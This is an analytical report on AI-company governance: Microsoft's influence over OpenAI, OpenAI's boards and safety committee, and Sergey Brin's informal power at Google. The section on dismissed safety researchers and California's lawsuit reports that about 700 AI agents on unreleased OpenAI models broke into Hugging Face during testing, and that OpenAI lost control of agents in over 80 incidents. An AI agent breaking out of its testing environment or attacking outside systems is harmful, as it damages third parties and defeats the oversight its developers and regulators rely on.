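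An observer, unlike a director, does not normally owe the organisation fiduciary duties. The observer's obligations come mainly from the agreement that creates the seat, and that agreement would usually require confidentiality. A Microsoft employee serving as a director would have had to put OpenAI's mission first when voting, but as an observer could listen on Microsoft's behalf, within the limits of the agreement. The seat therefore gave Microsoft better information without making it responsible for the board's decisions.

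Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, both cited by the FTC staff, linked the decision to scrutiny from competition authorities. This is plausible, because British and American inquiries were under way at the time and both treated a board seat as a possible source of influence. Microsoft probably lost little by leaving. A spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which would also hold regular meetings with stakeholders.

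### "Material influence" and control

The CMA opened its investigation on December 8, 2023, because of Microsoft's possible role in Altman's return. British merger law recognises three levels of control over a company. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. Next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy. The highest is a controlling interest, or outright legal control. Policy here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction. The CMA can review a deal that creates any of these levels of control or raises an existing level to a higher one.

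Microsoft accepted that it had material influence. OpenAI at first told the regulator, the CMA, that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. But in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and gave examples of Microsoft using them as leverage. By then OpenAI was seeking looser terms and planning to restructure, so it had an interest in making Microsoft look powerful. But the CMA found that the companies' internal documents also supported the view that Microsoft had a high degree of influence.

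On March 5, 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had found new investors, obtained computing power from other suppliers and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. Since Microsoft's influence had not risen to control, there was no merger to review. The CMA added that its decision did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

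The influence Microsoft admitted to was enough to allow a review, but only within a time limit, normally four months after a deal is completed or the facts become known. In 2019 the regulator had seen no reason to investigate OpenAI, which sold nothing in Britain. By 2023 the regulator was too late to review the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019, and could act only if Microsoft had gained more. Under a rule like this, influence that grows as a company becomes important can easily go unreviewed.

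The law firm Macfarlanes questioned why an inquiry mainly about jurisdiction took 15 months, and noted that the partnership changed during that time. The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the government's push for economic growth had "defanged" the regulator, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*. The reasoning is more careful than that criticism suggests, but it relies heavily on changes to the computing contract that Microsoft announced only six weeks before the decision.

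The FTC staff report of January 2025 described the rights in three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It did not address whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and it made no judgement about the partnerships' legality. The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired shares in revenue, rights to consult with the developers and various kinds of exclusivity. At least one developer had to give its partner advance notice of important decisions. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. To protect confidential information, the staff often did not identify the company concerned, so readers cannot assume that Microsoft held all these rights.

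### What Microsoft kept

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. It had previously held 32.5% on a comparable basis, according to Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise historic partnership*. Microsoft's exclusive licence would continue until AGI arrived. In return, OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft could pursue AGI without OpenAI, according to OpenAI's announcement.

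The two companies loosened the terms again on April 27, 2026, in an amendment that OpenAI (2026) published in summary.

| Lever | Under the 2023 agreements | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Largest investor, with capped returns | Major shareholder; also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Computing | Exclusive supplier | Primary supplier; products normally launch first on Azure, but OpenAI may use any cloud |
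| Intellectual property | Exclusive licence, with exceptions including AGI | Non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032 |
| Deals with others | Some needed Microsoft's consent | OpenAI can develop some products with other companies and sell all its products on any cloud |

Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had already made deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses before the amendment. The Financial Times reported in July that Amazon has since completed a $50 billion investment for a stake of roughly 5% (Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*). Such investments have probably reduced Microsoft's 27% stake.

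Microsoft still has a great deal of money at stake. It receives about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026). In the year to June 2026 it recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, including these payments, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). Its profit from OpenAI is smaller because it has to pay for the data centres. But Microsoft now can't easily afford to lose OpenAI as a customer, which gives OpenAI some influence in return.

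### Microsoft's case

Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams went without scarce computing power. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft wanted access to the technology because it was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on the investment. Nadella said the investments had "worked out well because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). He also said that other potential investors had passed.

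Microsoft has a strong defence of its conduct. Its directors owe duties to its own shareholders, who could fairly have complained if it had put $13 billion into a company run by a nonprofit and asked for no protection. The CMA described most of Microsoft's formal vetoes as typical for a financial investor. Microsoft also went years without using its right to appoint a director, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to take over the board.

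Microsoft's influence is a problem for OpenAI because Nadella answers to Microsoft's board, which can ask whether he protected the investment but has no reason to ask whether he served the nonprofit's mission. Only OpenAI's directors are accountable for that mission. A candidate's link to Google or Amazon was a good reason for Microsoft to object. For OpenAI, the same link might have been a conflict of interest or a useful contact with another supplier, and its directors should have weighed the two. They could refuse Microsoft's requests, as Nadella argued, but in November 2023 they could have lost most of their staff by doing so.

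### Would publishing the rights be enough?

If OpenAI had published its agreements with Microsoft in full in January 2023, employees, customers and legislators would have learned that Microsoft was the exclusive supplier, held a broad licence and could withhold consent to some deals. They would have learned more from the agreements than from Altman's statement to the Senate. Publication in 2019 might also have led the British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), to look more closely while it still could. The public versions of both official inquiries are much less useful than the full agreements would have been. The CMA removed passages at the companies' request, including most details of how Microsoft used its influence.

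But the contracts would not have revealed the text messages about the new board, because no contract gave Microsoft a say in it. They also would not have shown when Microsoft used an ordinary right to gain something else. In 2024, OpenAI told the CMA, the British competition regulator, that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in the planned restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA noted that the right was a type of investor protection, and that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

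To catch such uses of informal influence, OpenAI would need to record them as they happen. Its executives could tell the independent directors each time a partner withheld consent, delayed computing capacity or commented on a board candidate, and explain what the partner wanted. The directors could then judge whether the company had given way for good reasons. Even a well-informed board can refuse a partner only if the company can get money and computing capacity elsewhere. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI weakened mainly because other companies offered both, and those companies will want protection for their investments too.

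## OpenAI's board and safety committee since 2024

When Altman returned in November 2023, OpenAI's new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. The old board had been so small that three unrelated departures changed who held the majority, and it had known little beyond what executives chose to tell it. OpenAI has since done a lot to address the board's small size, but less to address its dependence on executives for information.

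### The changes of March 2024

On March 8, 2024, as the WilmerHale review ended, the board grew to seven. OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony Corporation; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman regained his seat the same day and was the only employee on the board. Employees had held half the seats before the crisis. Simo was independent when she joined but later became Altman's deputy. By June 2026, neither she nor Summers was a director.

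OpenAI announced that the board had also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, created more committees, and set up a hotline for employees and contractors to report problems anonymously. The hotline could help an engineer who learns that the company skipped a model's safety review. It would have helped Murati less in 2023, because Altman would have known that any account of a private conversation between them came from her.

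### From advice to a power to stop releases

In May 2024, as OpenAI began training its next major model, the directors formed a Safety and Security Committee. Taylor chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to advise the directors on whether his own company's precautions were adequate. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later, while Altman was still a member.

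Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 Kolter became chair of OpenAI's safety committee, Altman left it, and the committee could now delay launches as well as make recommendations. Taylor also left the committee. OpenAI said the committee would exercise its new power "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could stop a release alone. The directors defined the committee's authority in a written consent dated September 15, 2024, but OpenAI did not publish the document.

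The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI signed a year later, sets out the powers more clearly:

- The committee oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which a contract must guarantee.
- It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
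- Its chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and that board's committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security.

The committee can therefore stop a release, but its access to information is weaker. Company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and the chair's right to information covers only what reaches the company's directors. If executives told no director about a failed test, the chair would not automatically learn of it. The nonprofit can also ask for access to the company's models, research and employees when it reasonably needs them, though the committee first has to know what to ask about. If the two sides disagree about access, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision.

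Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit runs from AI that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health, according to Fortune (2025). A TechCrunch report republished as Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) credited the committee with the final say over models such as Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before the report. There is no publicly documented case of the committee halting a release, but this is hard to interpret. The committee may approve everything, or executives may fix problems when it asks or hold back models they expect it to reject, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

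### The Foundation and the Group

In December 2024, OpenAI's leaders proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. They planned to have OpenAI run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and paid for charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

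The plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose it. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". After both attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the Group's shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

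The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and does not depend on the size of its stake.

| | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation's own board | The Foundation's board alone |
| Who can remove directors | The Foundation's own board | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of the shareholders' votes |
| Whom or what directors must serve | The mission | On safety and security, only the mission; otherwise the mission along with shareholders' and others' interests |

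The two attorneys general's announcements did not mention the shareholders' power to remove the Group's directors. Campaigners who had opposed the restructuring found it in the Group's certificate of incorporation and described it in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the directors in any 12 months, and cannot choose the replacements. The power was also hard to use when the restructuring closed. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of the remaining votes, which they could not have reached without Microsoft.

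OpenAI made other commitments to the attorneys general. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent. The Group must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission or a material loss of the Foundation's own rights. California must also have advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the California agreement on its own, and a San Francisco court settles disputes under it, so these terms bind the company much more firmly than a policy the board could quietly rewrite.

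Some of these measures still rely on OpenAI to judge itself. The Group's own board decides whether a director has a tie that could compromise their judgement. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on where their loyalties lie, which the Group's chief compliance officer helps to give.

### Who sits on both boards

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Two bankers, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. The table shows the membership after those appointments, assuming nobody else had joined or left the committee since November 2025, when it had four members.

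| Directors | Foundation board | Group board | Safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards), Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zico Kolter (committee chair), Paul Christiano | Yes | Non-voting observers | Yes |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 5 |

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors therefore sit on the Group's board, and the Group has no director who is not also on the Foundation's. (Greg Brockman, who now runs most of the business, is on neither.)

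Few outside directors could know the subject as well as Christiano. He led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests until 2021, and helped develop a standard method of training language models with human feedback. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard to do with a committee that works in private.

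Christiano was appointed weeks before a deadline set by Delaware, which had required the Foundation to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the Group's board within a year of the restructuring. His appointment clearly meets that requirement. California's agreement specifies that "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant a director in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have given up a seat on the Group's board. OpenAI suggested this reading in *Our structure*, where it promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

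### If the committee wanted a halt and Altman objected

Suppose OpenAI is about to release a model and the committee thinks the model's safeguards are too weak, but Altman disagrees and wants to launch on time.

Before the committee can vote for a delay, it must learn of the weakness, and the people who brief it work for Altman. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules, but if a simple majority is enough, Kolter and Christiano need one more vote from D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman. All five must consider only the mission, so lost revenue is not a legitimate reason to vote against a delay. D'Angelo has opposed Altman before, voting to dismiss him in 2023.

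If three members of the safety committee vote to halt a release, it stops, and Altman has no veto. He could take the matter to the Group's board, but its directors must also ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, and the Group has agreed by contract to seek the committee's approval. He might do better to argue that the dispute is about product quality, not safety. Outsiders cannot tell who would decide that question, because OpenAI has not published the written consent that defines the committee's authority.

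Altman's other option is the Foundation's board. California's agreement has no rule on how members join or leave the committee, and normally the board that creates a committee also picks its members. Six of the Foundation's 11 votes would then be enough to replace them, and six directors, including Altman, are not on the committee. If those six voted together, they could replace everyone who had supported the halt, even if all five committee members voted against it. The outcome could depend on whether the conflict-of-interest policy lets Altman vote, because without him the other ten directors could split evenly and the committee's members would keep their seats.

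The six would face some obstacles. Only a director with no seat on the Group's board can chair the committee, so to replace Kolter they would have to choose Christiano, appoint someone new or take a colleague off the Group's board. California would be entitled to advance notice if they reduced the committee's authority, though perhaps not if they changed only its members. Delaware requires notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which more plausibly covers removing members. Either attorney general could argue in court that directors who removed colleagues to save a launch had betrayed the mission, but the court might take months to decide, and the launch could go ahead in the meantime.

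A purge would also be embarrassing, and the removed members could publicly explain why they were removed. Altman would more likely bargain with the committee over a short delay and a few extra safeguards. That compromise could well be the right result, but the public would probably never hear about it.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The most serious known safety failure at OpenAI involved unreleased models. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing. The committee's authority extends to development, so it could have demanded a more secure testing environment, but only if it had known that the existing one was weak. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

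OpenAI then brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom the paper later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the Journal that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). A week later OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", Chan reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not specify what each researcher had done.

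The researchers replied in an open letter to the safety committee and two other oversight groups at OpenAI. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave three separate accounts:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies, which the company was still writing at the time.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and kept his managers informed.
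- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked to lose the access when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. In posts on X that Chan quoted, Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

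No independent source has confirmed either version. A company may dismiss people who share its secrets, even with a safety organisation, and people who have just lost their jobs have reason to present their conduct favourably. But the researchers' accounts are more specific, and OpenAI's records should show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed and what Balesni told his managers. An investigator with access to those records could probably resolve much of the dispute within days.

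No public evidence shows that the board or the safety committee took part in the decision, and neither is known to have answered the letter. According to the letter, however, Balesni worked "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If so, some directors can judge from memory whether his contacts with outsiders were authorised. The researchers also mentioned rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, and said nobody at OpenAI had put that allegation to them.

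These dismissals bear on the committee's work, even though it has no stated role in hiring or firing and a chief executive could reasonably object if directors reviewed every dismissal. A rule about what safety staff may tell an outside evaluator is a safety practice, which the committee can oversee and, if necessary, order OpenAI to change. The researchers asked for clear rules of this kind and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will tend to stay silent, and the committee will hear less from anyone except the executives who brief it. The committee could have asked for the investigation's findings and told staff it had done so, without revealing anything confidential.

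### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16, 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that they misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and any profits from the violations. OpenAI says that it is building more isolated testing environments and adding monitoring, and that the July attack did not affect its customers' data.

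The suit's two legal claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of directors' duties. In the opening paragraphs of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta blames poor monitoring, a failure to follow internal policies and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He mentions tests "without proper oversight", but in those paragraphs he does not accuse the board or the safety committee of anything. He also quotes a warning, attributed to current and former employees, about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Its wording matches Christiano's statement on joining the committee.

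The directors may still have to explain themselves, because the Foundation is a defendant and its main task is to control the Group. The case could reveal how many of the 80 incidents the committee knew about, and when. If it knew of most of them, people will ask why it did not order better safeguards. If it knew of few, Kolter's right to see whatever the Group's directors see did little to keep the committee informed, presumably because those directors had not been told either.

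### For and against overlapping boards

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". A separate Foundation board would meet the company's managers less often and would depend on the Group's directors for news of the business. Its members could become as remote from OpenAI as Toner and McCauley seemed to many employees in 2023, when people who hardly knew the board would not accept its decision. Directors who sit on both boards can question Altman at a Group meeting and use what they learn when they vote for the Foundation. They also owe the same duty on both boards on safety matters, where a conflict between profit and the mission would be most dangerous.

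Critics answer that the Foundation's general control over the Group consists mainly of its power to appoint and remove directors, and that nine of the 11 people who hold this power also sit on the Group's board. The Not For Private Gain campaigners argue that the power would be "effectively meaningless" if these shared directors came to favour the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the nonprofit directors' attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but that attempt failed, and nobody on the board has tried anything similar since. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the directors largely defer to Altman.

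The duty to consider only the mission is also limited to safety and security. On lobbying, for example, the Group's directors may weigh shareholders' interests, and any objection from the Foundation would have to come through its own board, which is made up almost entirely of the same people. Even on safety, a legal duty cannot stop directors from thinking about a stock-market listing they discussed earlier that day. Besides its shares in the Group, the Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to many more if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This gives even the Foundation's independent directors some financial reason to prefer speed.

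The critics have the better case on general control, while OpenAI's point about information justifies some shared directors, but not nine. The safety committee needs members who know the business, but it also needs a majority who have no seat on the Group's board to lose by voting for a halt. At present only Kolter and Christiano, who are observers on that board, meet that condition. If D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman gave up a seat there and became an observer too, the committee would have that majority, eight directors would still sit on both boards, and OpenAI would satisfy California's agreement on either reading.

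## Sergey Brin at Google: a founder with no executive title

OpenAI's directors can dismiss Sam Altman if enough of them agree, but the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, have no such power over Sergey Brin. Brin is himself a director, he has no executive post to lose, and shareholders cannot vote him off the board without the support of his co-founder, Larry Page. Yet he has become one of the most influential people working on Gemini. The evidence for this is an internal memo, a few public remarks and the accounts of anonymous employees.

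### From retirement to the Gemini team

Brin's biography in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists executive posts until December 2019, when he stepped down as Alphabet's president, and only his board seat after that. He had planned to study physics in cafés after retiring, but the pandemic closed them. In 2025 he told an audience at Stanford University that he had felt himself "spiraling" and that staying retired would have been a big mistake.

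Brin returned to Google's offices when the company let small numbers of staff back in, and began working on what became Gemini. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work* that by 2023 Brin was going in three or four times a week, working with researchers and holding weekly discussions of new AI research. He was also reportedly involved in some hiring decisions, which are normally made by managers who have to answer for the people they choose.

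In February 2025, Brin sent the Gemini staff a memo, which the New York Times saw. *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* (Ma, 2025) reports that he recommended being in the office "at least every weekday" and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". He warned that working longer could lead to burnout. He also called the few people who did the bare minimum "highly demoralizing to everyone else". He wrote that the "final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google would have to "turbocharge" its efforts to win it.

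The memo did not change Google's rules. Employees still had to be in the office three days a week, and someone who worked 45 hours a week was not violating any policy. But that employee could not know whether a founder's opinion would affect their next promotion. Managers had to either enforce a standard the company had not adopted or let their staff ignore one of its founders.

Brin became more insistent in 2026, after Anthropic released a preview of its Claude Mythos model. In April he addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall and urged Google DeepMind to move faster, Cai reported. Other outlets had already reported that Brin was pushing to improve Gemini's coding.

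Business Insider reported in September that Brin and important members of the Gemini team have desks in a former micro-kitchen near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California (summarised in Fischer, 2026, *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini*). The room is now an improvised command centre. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, works there too, and teams that develop Gemini's coding abilities sit nearby.

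The evidence for these claims varies a good deal in strength.

| Claim about Brin | Evidence |
|---|---|
| He has done programming work on recent projects, particularly Gemini | Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, on the record |
| He recommended a 60-hour week to Gemini staff | A memo that the New York Times saw |
| He takes a direct part in technical and strategic decisions about Gemini | Eight current and former employees who spoke to Business Insider |
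| He urged key staff to go all in on Gemini | Two anonymous people who spoke to Cai |
| He told the April town hall that the lab should move faster | One of those two people |
| He pushed resources towards recursive self-improvement | One anonymous person who spoke to Cai |
| He backed Kavukcuoglu | One anonymous person who spoke to Cai |

Google declined to comment to Cai or to make Brin available for an interview. Some of the same people may have spoken to both Cai and Business Insider, so the two reports may not be independent. Still, Brin very likely influences Gemini, since his own memo and Hassabis's remarks agree with the anonymous accounts.

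The claim about recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) is the most important one for safety, but it is vague. Cai does not report how much computing power or how many staff moved, or whether Kavukcuoglu or Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, approved the change. Brin may have redirected a large programme, or he may have argued for one side in a discussion that managers then settled. In the second case he would have acted much like any senior researcher, although unlike most of them he can help to vote out the board.

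### Why other shareholders cannot remove him

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. On April 6, 2026, there were about 5.82 billion Class A shares and 836 million Class B shares, for a total of 14.18 billion votes. Page and Brin own most of the Class B shares.

| Holder | Class B shares | Votes | Share of all votes |
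|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | 389 million | 3.89 billion | 27.4% |
| Sergey Brin | 359 million | 3.59 billion | 25.3% |
| Everyone else | 88 million | 6.70 billion, mostly from Class A | 47.3% |

Removing a director takes a majority of all the votes, or just over 7.09 billion. Shareholders other than the two founders have 6.70 billion, so even if they all voted to remove Brin, they would be about 390 million votes short.

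Other shareholders could vote Brin off the board only if Page joined them. Even then, they would need another 3.2 billion votes, a little under half of those that neither founder holds. Brin's own shares are therefore not enough to protect his seat. It is safe because Page, who has sat on the board with him since 1998, would have to turn against him.

Waiting for the next election would not help the other shareholders either. All the directors stand every year, and Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require each to win a majority of the votes present at the meeting. If Page and Brin both vote, they have that majority however many others turn up. Together they can also remove any other director without giving a reason, including the independent ones who might want to question Brin. (Whether Brin counts in law as a controlling shareholder, with duties of his own, depends on a separate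 definition.)

In 2026 a shareholder proposed giving every voting share one vote. Under that rule, Brin would have had 5.4% of the votes and Page 5.8%, and the other shareholders could have removed either of them. The proposal failed. It needed a majority of the votes present, and Brin and Page had enough votes between them to defeat it.

Alphabet's board had opposed the change. It argued that the current structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and lets the company take large risks over long periods, as it has with AI. This defence is reasonable and could matter for safety, since a company whose founders cannot be voted out could hold back a dangerous model for a year while its share price fell. But the same votes also protect a founder who wants to go faster, and by every account Brin has been asking to do so.

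### Pichai's position between Brin and the board

Pichai manages the people Brin urges on. The Gemini teams report to Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, and Pichai answers to a board that includes Brin.

Suppose Brin asks a Gemini team to move some of its chips to a project he prefers, and Kavukcuoglu thinks this is a mistake. Kavukcuoglu can refuse, and Pichai has the authority to tell staff that only their managers can move resources. But Pichai would then be overruling one of the two people who could together replace the whole board, which decides whether he keeps his job. Either executive might well decide that a few thousand chips are not worth the argument. If they allow the move and the project fails, Kavukcuoglu will have to explain why the other work fell behind.

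Brin's position resembles Greg Brockman's at OpenAI in 2023, except that Brockman formally had a manager and fellow directors who could remove him from the board, while Brin seems to have neither.

Alphabet has some safeguards. Seven of its ten directors are independent (the exceptions are Page, Brin and Pichai), and one of the seven, John Hennessy, chairs the board. The independent directors meet without the other three at every regular board meeting. A committee of only independent directors sets executives' pay and reviews senior managers' performance each year, so Brin does not directly judge Pichai's performance. Page, Brin and Pichai make up an Executive Committee that can act on important business matters, but it did not meet in 2025.

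These safeguards are weaker for AI. In 2026 a group of investors asked Alphabet to make its Audit Committee of three independent directors formally responsible for overseeing AI. They pointed out that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' written duties the previous October. The board replied that the proposal was unnecessary because "the entire Board — not just a single committee" oversees AI strategy and regularly discusses it.

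Brin sits on the board, so when the directors discuss whether Gemini is heading in the right direction, one of the people responsible for that direction takes part and has a vote. The directors can discuss it again without him in their private session, but by then they may have heard his case and not the case of the managers who disagree with him.

The Risk and Compliance Committee would be better suited to such questions. All three members are independent, and it can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with full access to the company's records and employees. The board says the committee's work covers risks related to AI "as needed". Alphabet created the committee in October 2025, and it met once that year.

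### The reorganisation of August 2026

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced new leadership for Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the lab no longer has a chief executive of its own. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for the lab.

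Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day after 27 years to found a company with several colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's original technical leaders. Another Gemini leader, Noam Shazeer, had gone to OpenAI in June. Someone of Dean's standing could presumably tell a founder he was wrong with less risk than most employees, so these departures may have left fewer people who could argue with Brin as equals on technical questions.

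Four of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had become the central figure in Gemini's development after his promotion in 2025, and one of them said he had Brin's backing. As Cai reports it, the source did not say whether Brin had proposed Kavukcuoglu, pressed Pichai to appoint him or simply thought well of him, so the remark is not enough to conclude that Brin chose the lab's new head.

Pichai had other reasons for the choice. Kavukcuoglu was already Hassabis's deputy. He had reported directly to Pichai since becoming Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had left his deputies to manage Gemini soon after starting it in 2023. People in Google's cloud business, which competes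 with the lab for chips, expected to get on better with Kavukcuoglu.

Brin's opinion probably counted for something, though. A chief executive choosing between candidates will usually know which one a founder with a quarter of the votes prefers, even if the founder doesn't ask for anything. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom decisions benefit, but this gives only a weak hint here because the appointment suited Pichai and the cloud business as well as Brin.

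*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several DeepMind engineers saw the change as a shift of power from London, where the lab began, to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and its autonomy in research. But Brin and Kavukcuoglu now work in the same room in California. Like the outsiders in Freeman's groups, a London team leader with a formal say over part of Gemini could easily find that the two men had discussed a decision at length before anyone in London heard about it.

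### The case for Brin's involvement

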